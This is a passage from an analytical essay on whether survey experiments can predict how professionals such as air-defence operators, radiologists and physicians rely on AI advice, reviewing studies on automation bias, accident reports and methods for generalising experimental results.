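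Months with a reliable system will therefore probably increase reliance. Horowitz and Kahn read earlier research as showing that experience builds trust and reduces aversion, and Lyell and Coiera found more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids. A visible failure can reduce reliance. Horowitz and Kahn also cite a study in which distrust grew after an error even though the system was normally very reliable. An operator's reliance may therefore rise for months and then drop suddenly, whereas the survey measures how people respond to a system they have just started using. The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice is encouraging, but it doesn't show what they would do after six months of correct recommendations.

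### Why the airplane task has no omission errors

An omission error is missing something, such as a hostile airplane, because the system gave no alert. To measure these errors, an experiment must include events that people can miss and an aid that sometimes fails to announce them, as Skitka's flight simulator did.

In the aircraft survey, a question directs respondents to each airplane, and they have to identify it before they see any advice. They therefore can't overlook an airplane because the algorithm gave no alert. The control rounds don't test for this either, because respondents learn that there is no advice only after they have answered. Someone who stops watching for danger whenever their equipment gives no warning could complete all ten rounds without showing that habit.

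### A more vivid task

Vivid staging might make a hypothetical decision feel more real. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments about drone strikes that tried this. Participants first saw pictures of civilians (including children), a drone firing a missile, and the devastation after a strike. They also read that any enemies they spared would harm civilians, so refusing to fire was risky too.

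In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each photograph marked the site as occupied by enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. If they fired, they saw an animation of the site exploding.

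The robot introduced itself as fallible, but it could not analyse the pictures at all. It agreed with each participant in half the rounds and disagreed in the rest, whether or not the participant was right. In the first experiment, undergraduates sat across from a life-sized robot or a projection of one. In the second, Americans recruited online saw one of three virtual robots.

| | Undergraduates | Online participants |
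|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy fell by 18.3 and 23.7 percentage points in the rounds where the robot disagreed with a person's answer. Those were half of all rounds, and people hardly ever changed an answer the robot had confirmed, so accuracy over the whole task fell by about 9 and 12 points.

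The undergraduates followed the robot selectively. If their first answers were as accurate in the rounds with disagreement as overall, the averages imply that they gave up 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. For the online participants, the same calculation gives 70% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones. The online result contradicts Holbrook and colleagues' regression, in which people in both experiments were more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones. First answers may have been unusually accurate in the rounds with disagreement, or one of the published averages may be wrong. The data are public, so somebody could check.

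Politeness towards something that resembles a person can't explain much of why participants deferred to the robot. People changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with the talking humanoid, and in 65.1% even when a machine without a human body reported its opinion in a text box. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were also more likely to defer, which Holbrook and colleagues take as evidence of trust in its competence. This evidence is weaker because participants gave the ratings after the task, and someone who had just deferred to a robot several times might call it intelligent to justify herself.

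Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust, and the term fits because the advice was random. But participants didn't know that, and they had only middling confidence in the answers they gave up. It is not obviously foolish for someone who has half forgotten what she saw to follow a machine supposedly built to read such images.

In the nine-country survey, respondents switched in at most 46% of disagreements, so the more vivid drone task produced more reliance. We can't conclude that vividness was the reason, because the drone images had vanished by the time the robot spoke, and the robot repeated its objection before the participant decided whether to fire. To isolate the effect of vividness, Holbrook and colleagues would have had to give some people the same memory task without the children and the explosions.

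The drone task is also hypothetical. Nobody died, and participants never learned whether they had been right. The undergraduates received course credit and the online participants $4.50, apparently regardless of accuracy. Participants said they took the task seriously, but the second experiment excluded anyone who did not. They were also less willing to change "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill even in a simulation, but people may also avoid looking bloodthirsty in a game.

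Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task did not resemble real military procedures and was not especially stressful. They suspect that stress would make people trust machines more. But the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode a correct system under extreme stress, which suggests that stress can also make people trust machines less.

### When a substitute task gives the wrong answer

A small change in what participants have to do can reverse a result. Buçinca and colleagues showed this with 24 pictures of meals. An AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients in each meal, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

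In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, a proxy task researchers often use to test whether people understand a system. In the other, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals, 65 of them with the AI's recommendations and explanations.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Trust with example meals (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredient lists (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
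| Preferred explanation | Example meals (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| Correct when the AI erred, example meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

A designer who used only the prediction task would have concluded that people preferred the examples and that the two explanations worked equally well. When people made their own decisions, they preferred the ingredient lists, even though the examples helped them catch considerably more of the AI's errors. The differences in trust are small, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

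The researchers suspect that attention explains the reversal. People have to study an explanation to predict what the AI will do, so they prefer the kind that takes less effort. When they judge the meal, they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. In a third study, 11 people judged the meals while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay closer attention.

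Respondents in the aircraft task identify the airplane rather than predict the algorithm's answer, so the task is not a proxy in this sense. But it directs their attention to the advice, which is the only new information on the screen, and they have to answer again immediately after reading it. An operator may glance at a recommendation among a dozen other signals, or miss it. The survey will understate how often operators accept errors if attention makes people examine advice more critically, and overstate it if attention gives the advice more influence than it would have on a crowded screen.

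The task that Buçinca and colleagues call "actual", judging the meals, is realistic only in comparison with their other task. The participants were crowd workers who earned $5 however well they did, and nobody had to eat the meals. The experiments show that results from one artificial task can fail to predict results from a slightly more realistic one. How well results from the second task would predict a dietitian's behaviour is unknown.

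### Surveys checked against real votes

Survey experiments can also match reality closely. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, tested this in Switzerland, where some municipalities held referendums until 2003 on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, origin, education, language skills and integration, and voted in secret. Because the researchers knew what the leaflets contained, they could estimate how much each characteristic had influenced the results.

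"Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior" compares survey answers with real votes on immigrants' citizenship applications in Swiss municipalities. In those votes, the rejection rate was about 15 to 19 percentage points higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from the Netherlands. Education made a difference of about 3 points, and sex and age made almost none. In 2014, 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities judged similar descriptions of invented applicants, each in one of five randomly assigned survey formats. The most accurate format came within 2 points of the real effects on average, even though the survey took place more than ten years after the votes and people have reason to hide their prejudices on this subject.

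The most accurate format showed two applicants side by side in a table, although another format looked more like the leaflets, which had described applicants one at a time in a short text. Hainmueller and colleagues had thought that comparing applicants might make people more engaged. Visible realism is therefore a poor guide to whether a survey will predict behaviour, so the drone task's explosions alone are not a reason to prefer it.

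Swiss voters and Swiss survey respondents do nearly the same thing. Both read a few facts about a stranger, take as long as they like, and accept or reject her with no consequences for themselves. Identifying an airplane on duty has much less in common with identifying one in a survey, so the Swiss result gives the aircraft survey only limited support.

Hainmueller and colleagues also validated the effects of the characteristics, not the overall acceptance rate. By analogy, their result gives more support to the survey's estimate of how much a description of the adviser changes switching than to its estimate of how often people switch. Even for effects, a typical error of 2 points is much smaller than a penalty of 15 to 19 points but larger than the 1.7-point effect of the testing label.

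### Do respondents try to please the researcher?

Other critics worry about demand effects, in which respondents guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. In the aircraft survey, a respondent might switch more often for the "extensively tested" adviser only because the description suggests that the researcher expects it.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this by telling some people the hypothesis in advance. They repeated five well-known experiments in surveys with over 12,000 respondents and calculated:

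Demand effect = effect among people told the hypothesis − effect among people not told

If respondents wanted to help the researchers, the difference would be positive, but Mummolo and Peterson found no detectable difference on average. They then offered some people 25 cents to answer in the way that would confirm the hypothesis. This sometimes increased the effect, but they still found no detectable difference when they pooled all the experiments. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of research in experimental economics, similarly concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with such effects.

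These results are reassuring, with two qualifications. First, most survey experiments show each person only one version, which makes the purpose hard to guess. The aircraft survey shows each person both advisers and both labels, so people can easily see what varies. Mummolo and Peterson included one experiment where people compared two news items with different sources, and they found no consistent demand effect there either. Second, their results cannot rule out small demand effects, and one of less than two points would be enough to produce the testing label's effect.

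The other qualification is that many people may have failed to help because they weren't paying attention, as Mummolo and Peterson infer. Without any hint, about a third of the respondents picked the right hypothesis from a list, and many who had read it minutes earlier still couldn't. Inattentive people are unlikely to fake a result for the researcher's benefit, but they are also unlikely to treat an invented airplane as they would a real one.

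### The case for leaving things out

An experimenter may deliberately leave out the radar, the colleagues and the court of inquiry. If she wants to know whether people follow a well-tested adviser more readily, other details add noise or give people another reason to switch. The theory that descriptions of testing affect reliance should hold when people have only the description to go on. If the label had made no difference in the aircraft survey, that result would have counted against the theory, even without a realistic control room.

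This defence works for the claim that a mechanism exists. It doesn't establish that the mechanism still matters once the missing elements return. Suppose that an operator treats "extensively tested" as equivalent to having seen the system get 9 out of 10 cases right, and "still undergoing testing" as 6 out of 10. Before she has used the system, the label changes her estimate of its accuracy by 30 percentage points. She then watches it get 95 of 100 cases right:

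Extensively tested: (9 + 95) / 110 = 94.5%

Still undergoing testing: (6 + 95) / 110 = 91.8%

After those 100 cases, the gap has shrunk to 2.7 points because her own experience now outweighs the description. Even if a survey measured the label's initial effect perfectly, an agency that used the result to predict her beliefs at this point would expect a gap eleven times its actual size.

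## What do studies of people doing their own jobs show?

Researchers have tested radiologists, physicians, soldiers and pilots on controlled versions of their own work. Others have followed child-welfare screeners, judges and doctors as they made decisions about real people. In the controlled studies, professionals often accept bad advice, sometimes more readily than the public did in the aircraft survey. They seem less easily swayed when deciding about real people, but those studies are harder to interpret.

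### Radiologists and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. It was right about all the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong about 12 of the next 40.

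| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% | 71% |

The last column averages the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. The AI was right 70% of the time, so radiologists with little or moderate experience would have done better by copying every suggestion. They departed from about a fifth of the right suggestions and seldom corrected the wrong ones. Experience made hardly any difference when the AI was right, but more than doubled accuracy when it was wrong.

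The fall from 80% to 20% overstates the damage from wrong advice, because it compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI. If the least experienced group would have rated 55% of the images correctly unaided, right advice raised their accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 35. A radiologist who gave a wrong rating also may not have followed the AI, since BI-RADS has several categories and she may have chosen a different wrong one.

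*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated and therefore treats the results as a measure of how radiologists respond to purported AI advice, not of how they use a product in a clinic. Still, the mammogram study is hard to reconcile with Ziadeh and Knoche's finding that experts show much weaker automation bias on familiar tasks. Rating mammograms is a familiar task for radiologists, and even the most experienced group got over half of the images wrong when the AI advice was wrong.

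Another mammography experiment came closer to testing errors of omission, which the aircraft task cannot produce. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time in these cases. At least part of the problem was therefore that radiologists failed to look, which Skitka had wanted to distinguish from looking and discounting the evidence.

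### Physicians and language models

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) set out the design and planned analysis of a ChatGPT trial three weeks before the trial began in June 2025. The results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

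Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, and the other group averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7.

That average includes the three cases without errors. If both groups of physicians did equally well on those, the loss on the flawed cases was 14 / 0.5 = 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors lowered only their scores, their average loss was 28 / 0.7 = 40 points per flawed case. This estimate is rough, but it shows how an average over all cases and physicians can hide heavy reliance by some physicians.

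The training did not make physicians immune to bad advice, but it may have helped. Every participant had received it, so the trial cannot show how untrained physicians would have done. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the 14 points combine the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did include a baseline without AI. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, their accuracy fell significantly below that baseline when the AI was wrong.

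Physicians can also make too little use of a good system. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work through cases with their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4, an older language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the cases directly, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it.

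The physicians may have rejected good advice, or they may never have received it, because a model's answer depends on what the user asks. Qazi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by preparing the recommendations in advance. The two trials are compatible, because a physician who consults an AI on half of her cases and believes whatever it says will miss some of the benefit of a good system and still be misled when a system is wrong.

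*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of a way to make physicians more selective about which AI recommendations they follow. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Some physicians were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each recommendation, they saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

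The paper calls these cues a nudge, but physicians can also use the rating for each case to tell which recommendations to doubt. So the improvement may come from better information, more careful thinking or both. To separate these effects, the researchers could have shown a third group a traffic light with a reminder to take care but with colours chosen at random.

Most randomised trials of physicians using language models have relied on written cases or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. These trials test real doctors on invented patients, so they share part of the aircraft survey's weakness.

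### Soldiers, pilots and simulated machines

One kind of combat identification aid consists of a laser on a soldier's rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. The laser sends a query, and the transponder replies. If no reply comes, the target may be hostile or neutral, or a friend whose transponder does not work. How far a soldier should rely on this silence depends on how often transponders fail. If half of the people he meets are friends, the rest are enemies, and a share f of friendly transponders fail, then:

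Chance that a silent target is hostile = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × f)

The chance is about 95% if f is 5% and 67% if f is 50%, so a soldier who doesn't know f cannot tell how readily to shoot.

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises experiments on this problem by Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands for Canada's defence research agency. The researchers recorded how often participants shot enemies and how often they shot friends. From these two rates they calculated how well participants told the two apart and how willing they were to shoot. They then compared that willingness with the level that would have been best given the aid's reliability, to see whether participants relied on the aid too much or too little.

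Participants had difficulty estimating how reliable the aid was, but when the researchers told them, their trust and reliance became appropriate. The simulated aids differed from real prototypes in how they were activated and how they gave feedback, so the researchers varied both in a second experiment. The changes affected trust but generally not reliance. This is mildly encouraging for the use of simplified tasks, since details that change what people say about a system may not change how they use it.

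These experiments are better evidence about the task than about soldiers, because Bryant doesn't describe the people who used the aid as military personnel. In another simulation from the same project, the participants were 28 Canadian reservists, who patrolled a virtual village and decided whom to engage. They mistook friendly or neutral people for enemies somewhat more often after the instructions had led them to expect a threat, but the effect was marginal.

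In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police fired live ammunition at targets while wearing goggles that obscured their vision to different degrees. Their rifles carried an identification system that was 100% reliable in some parts of the experiment and 60% reliable in others. The system's reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets they shot, and the size of that effect depended on how well they could see. Neither reliability nor vision had a significant effect on how many threats they missed.

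Joseph Lyons and colleagues at the US Air Force and two contractors put 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each of six scenarios, a pilot monitored four drones and chose one to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one drone malfunctioned. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that this did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three.

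Lyons suggests that trained operators may judge each machine separately, whereas students in earlier studies let one failure colour their view of all of them. But 13 pilots are too few to rule out such an effect. If a faulty drone lowered trust in the others by half a standard deviation of the pilots' individual changes in trust, a study of this size would fail to detect the decline about 60% of the time. The finding is also only about trust, and the pilots may have chosen drones for the strike for other reasons.

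### Decisions about real people

Screeners at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports their agency should investigate. A computer gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. For some time, a technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out which scores the system should have shown and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

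The screeners changed their behaviour when the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

A "wrong" score in this study is one that the software miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can also be a poor guide to the danger a child is in, and the study cannot show whether screeners noticed when that happened. The miscalculations were also not randomly assigned. If they mostly affected families with unusual records, screeners may have treated those families differently for reasons other than the wrong scores.

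The political scientist Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk assessment for some arrested people and not for others. The assessment estimates whether someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), which covers about 1,900 cases, reports that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people later did. There were hints that the assessment led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky.

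The overall effect can be small even if a judge relies on the assessment. Suppose a judge who hadn't seen the tool's recommendations would make the same decision in 80 of 100 cases. In ten others she would detain someone the tool recommends releasing, and in the last ten she would release someone it recommends detaining. If she followed the tool every time, she would change 20 decisions, but the number of people detained would stay the same. To measure her reliance, we would need to know how often she changed her mind when the recommendation differed from her first answer, which judges in court do not record.

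A more recent medical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for traces of reliance in doctors' notes. It randomly assigned patients to consultations with or without the help of a chatbot called PreA. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell from a doctor's notes if PreA had been used. The classifier did little better than guessing, and the two groups' notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, treatment plans or three other areas.

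The paper presents this as compelling evidence that physicians had not directly adopted the chatbot's content. But if the chatbot usually suggested what a physician would have written anyway, notes copied from it would look much like notes written without it. A more direct test would compare each note with the chatbot's assessment, focusing on cases where that assessment was wrong.

### How do the results compare?

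| Study | People and setting | How the AI's errors arose | Reliance found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, test images | Planted in 12 of 40 | Too much: accuracy 37 to 60 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice |
| AuntMinnie | Radiologists, test images | AI missed cancers | Too much: sensitivity 32 points lower |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians, written cases | Planted in 3 of 6 | Too much: score 14 points lower |
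| Goh and colleagues | 50 physicians, written cases | The model's own | Possibly too little: gain of 2 points |
| Wang, Jamieson and Hollands | Simulated combat | Unreliable identification | Appropriate once participants knew the reliability |
| Lyons and colleagues | 13 fighter pilots, simulator | One faulty drone in 4 of 6 scenarios | Trust only: no detectable loss of trust in the other drones |
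| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child-welfare screeners, live | Technical fault | Selective: wrong scores followed less often |
| Kosuke Imai and colleagues | A judge, about 1,900 live cases | The tool's own | Unclear: little overall effect on decisions |
| *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* | Physicians, live | The chatbot's own | Unclear: no detectable effect on notes |

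The numbers in the last column are not directly comparable. Inexperienced radiologists wrongly rated 80% of the 12 images on which the AI was wrong, but those errors made up 24% of all 40 ratings (0.80 × 12 / 40). The cadets' 3.9% also counts rounds with right advice, so comparing it with the 80% would make the radiologists look 20 times as easily misled. The cadets' 8.3% covers only rounds with wrong advice, but it still measures something different, because the radiologists' figure includes mistakes they would have made without any advice.

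In both the lay surveys and the professional studies, wrong advice misleads people, and those with more skill or experience resist it better, as the West Point cadets and the very experienced radiologists did. People in both also respond to information about how good the adviser is, but the size of the response varies greatly. The testing label moved the public by less than two percentage points, whereas telling participants the combat aid's actual reliability was enough to make their reliance appropriate. The difference may be due more to the information than to the people, because a vague description gives anyone little to act on.

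The surveys are a poor guide to how much professionals rely on AI. The cadets were harder to mislead than the public, but assuming the same of experts in general would not have predicted the mammography results. The aircraft task gives respondents too little information beyond the advice itself to predict that screeners would often catch faulty scores. Horowitz and Kahn's claim that reliance rises and then falls with AI background remains untested among professionals. The physicians with 20 hours of training might be the overconfident beginners the theory describes, but nobody compared them with physicians who had less training or much more.

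In the table, the studies of live decisions find weaker or more selective reliance on AI. Real stakes may not be the reason, because these studies also differ from the others in profession, type of advice and frequency of errors, and two of the three could have missed substantial reliance. The evidence would be much stronger if the same radiologists read test images and real ones with the same system.

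### Why is evidence from the field so hard to read?

A researcher running an experiment knows the right answer because she chose the case, but people in court may never learn it. If a judge detains someone whom the tool would have released, nobody can observe whether he would have committed a crime. Suppose a judge overrides the tool and detains 100 people, 20 of whom would have been arrested again if released. Judged by rearrests, she was right about 20 and wrong about 80, but her records would look the same if she had been right about 80 and wrong about 20.

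Randomly withholding the advice, as in Dane County, lets researchers measure its effect on decisions but does not supply these missing outcomes. Researchers can still draw conclusions about groups by combining the randomisation with assumptions about how people would behave, but they can't say which individual overrides were mistakes. The same problem affects child welfare, where the agency may never learn that a family it did not investigate is unsafe.

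Most organisations give a new tool to everybody at once or start with the most willing department, rather than withholding its advice at random. Researchers can then see how often users agree with the tool, but not how often they would have reached the same decision without it. They must also wait for the tool to make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study reliance on wrong scores only because the software failed.

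Military studies are often small too. *Leading the Convoy* compared what 29 members of special operations forces and 126 undergraduates did when human and automated advice conflicted. The average ages were 38 and 19, so any difference between the groups could be due to age as easily as to military training.

A real exercise may not yield useful data, even when researchers have access to it. The Canadian project had set aside most of its budget for 2008–09 to collect data in the field. Bryant reports that the exercise the project considered did not allow direct measurement of the relevant performance. The forward air controllers, who make key identification decisions, were helping to run the exercise and contributed no data. The project spent $65,000 of its $100,000 and never ran the field evaluation.

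Outsiders learn about actual operations largely from what armed forces and journalists disclose. Kahn and colleagues cite a news report for their account of how American commanders used the Maven Smart System to speed up targeting in the war against Iran. They also discuss Lavender, an Israeli system that helps identify suspected combatants. Early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to review its suggestions, but Kahn and colleagues consider this probably wrong and point instead to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. Without records of which suggestions the operators rejected, outsiders cannot tell from either account how much the operators relied on Lavender.

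### What accident reports add

Accident investigators can often obtain recordings and interview crews when researchers seldom can. In March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to the British board of inquiry, the criteria for that classification were too broad and the aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery was also operating without its usual communications links. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system.

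The term "automation bias" is hard to apply to this case because Kahn and colleagues distinguish an operator who relies on a system too much from an organisation whose procedures require it. If the Patriot crew acted as they were trained to, a survey of their personal tendency to accept advice would have missed an important cause, and replacing them with more sceptical people might not have helped.

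The crew of the USS Vincennes misread or disregarded correct data from the ship's system and shot down a civilian airliner, killing 290 people. The American military's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the system had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members reported that it was descending and linked it to a code used by Iranian fighters. Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as rejecting the ship's correct identification of the airliner, but the system was not designed to identify the type of aircraft, so it had not identified the airliner as civilian. The case is therefore a weaker example of algorithm aversion than it first appears.

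Neither report can give a rate of over-reliance or under-reliance, because investigators study disasters, and nobody writes a comparable report when a crew rejects a false alarm and an aircraft flies on safely. Suppose Patriot crews fired on two of the friendly aircraft that their systems wrongly classified as threats in 2003. They followed half of the wrong classifications if there were four, but one in 200 if there were 400, and the two losses would look the same either way.

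The number of flights is not enough to calculate how often Patriot crews accepted a mistaken classification. The Army would need a record of every mistaken classification, including those that crews overrode. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in its 2005 review that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties in a war with some 60 Patriot units, creating millions of opportunities for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, and the rate per observation is far lower. These rates describe only how often the whole system destroyed a friendly aircraft.

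## How could a survey experiment support a claim about operators?

A survey experiment can measure how often people follow wrong advice, but only for the people, task and setting in the experiment. Accident reports can't give this rate for operators. To apply the experiment's result to operators, a researcher has to show that the differences between the experiment and the operators' work don't affect the rate, or adjust for them.

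Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, sort these differences into four kinds. For the aircraft survey, they might look like this:

| Dimension | Nine-country survey | Air-defence unit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Members of the public | Trained operators |
| Treatment | One sentence about how well the adviser has been tested | A system that the operator has used for months |
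| Outcome | A second answer on a screen | Firing or holding fire |
| Context | An online survey | A unit with superiors, procedures and other sensors |

The cadet study brought the people closer to operators but left the treatment and outcome as they were.

Researchers can sometimes correct for differences in people or contexts after an experiment, if they have measured whatever makes the effect vary. Egami and Hartman see no general way to correct for differences in treatments and outcomes without very strong assumptions, so researchers have to make both realistic from the start. One of their examples is Lauren Young's experiment in Zimbabwe on whether fear makes opposition supporters less willing to dissent. Young could not safely measure acts of dissent such as attending opposition meetings, so she asked about hypothetical acts with different levels of risk and also measured a mild real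 one, wearing a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan.

### Size or only direction?

The direction of an effect is enough to test a theory that operators rely more on a well-tested adviser. Its size matters when an army is deciding whether better descriptions of its AI systems are worth the cost.

Egami and Hartman show that generalizing the direction of an effect requires weaker assumptions than generalizing its size. Researchers deliberately vary the people, treatments, outcomes or contexts in a study, and assume that the effect on operators lies between the smallest and largest effects in the study. If all of those effects are positive, the effect on operators must be positive too.

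Some of the results may be uncertain, so Egami and Hartman adapt a test of how many of them support the prediction. Suppose that a researcher tests a label on students, cadets and airline pilots and gets one-sided p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20. She adjusts them as follows:

At least one group: 3 × 0.01 = 0.03

At least two groups: 2 × 0.02 = 0.04

All three groups: 1 × 0.20 = 0.20

She can claim that the label works in at least two of the groups. The effect in the remaining group may be zero or negative, so the effect on operators may be too.

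Even three clear results would not be enough if operators fell outside the range those results covered. In Zimbabwe, fear might affect dangerous acts of dissent much less than it affected any of the outcomes Young measured. Similarly, students, cadets and pilots answering a harmless survey may all differ in the same way from a crew deciding whether to fire.

### Reweighting the public to resemble operators

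To carry over an effect's size, researchers often give more weight to respondents who resemble the target population. Suppose that the same advice comes from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and that the AI label affects skilled and unskilled respondents differently:

| Skill | Effect of AI label on switching | Share of respondents | Share of operators | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
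| Low | +6 points | 80% | 10% | 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125 |
| High | −2 points | 20% | 90% | 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 |

Average among respondents: 0.80 × 6 + 0.20 × (−2) = 4.4 points

Average with the operators' skill mix: 0.10 × 6 + 0.90 × (−2) = −1.2 points

The label makes respondents as a whole switch more, but the reweighted estimate is that it makes operators switch slightly less. This estimate depends mainly on the few skilled respondents, so it is less precise. If there are 1,000 respondents, the weighted sample contains about as much information as 246 people with equal weights:

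1,000² / (800 × 0.125² + 200 × 4.5²) = 246

The loss can be larger in practice. *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) reweights an experiment in which young people in Northern Uganda applied for cash grants. The grants increased vocational training by an estimated 337 hours among the participants. Reweighting to the region's population lowered the estimate to 207 hours and raised its standard error from 16 to 68.

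Huang is mainly concerned about people whom no weight can represent. Every participant had completed an application and passed a screening, but many people in the region could not or would not have done so, and the experiment provides no information about them.

The same problem arises if no respondent resembles an operator. Suppose that 60% of operators in each skill group have practised on the real system, and that none of the respondents have. Huang shows that the error then depends on how many people are missing and how differently they respond:

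Error = share missing × (effect among people like the respondents − effect among the missing people)

If the AI label raises switching by 4 points among operators who have practised, the true average for all operators is 0.4 × (−1.2) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.9 points. The reweighted estimate of −1.2 is too low by 3.1 points and has the wrong sign. Recruiting more members of the public or asking them more questions would not correct this error. Everyone in a real air-defence crew has trained, so the missing share is 100% and the estimate would depend entirely on the assumption that training makes no difference.

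A milder problem is that respondents may differ from operators in a relevant trait that nobody measured, such as calmness under time pressure. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) proposes limits on the resulting error. Researchers can calculate how strongly such a trait would have to be related to both taking part and the size of the effect to reverse the effect's sign. They can then compare that threshold with how strongly the traits they measured are related to both. If calmness would have to matter five times as much as skill, which they measured, a change of sign is unlikely.

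### An improved airplane study

The surest way to deal with missing operators is to include some. A study might begin with this claim:

When an AI wrongly contradicts a correct identification, trained air-defence operators adopt its answer less often than members of the public do.

The claim doesn't include a reason for the difference between groups, so researchers don't have to separate the effects of training from those of selection. It doesn't involve human advisers either, so researchers can drop the human analyst, who appears in four of the nine conditions in Horowitz and Kahn's design, and use those rounds for AI advice. Without the human analyst, though, the experiment can't show that people treat AI differently from a colleague.

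Researchers could recruit 1,000 members of the public and 140 operators from several units, and give everyone the same survey during the same weeks. Getting access to the operators would be the hardest part. Official approval could take longer than the rest of the study, and one refusal could end the project.

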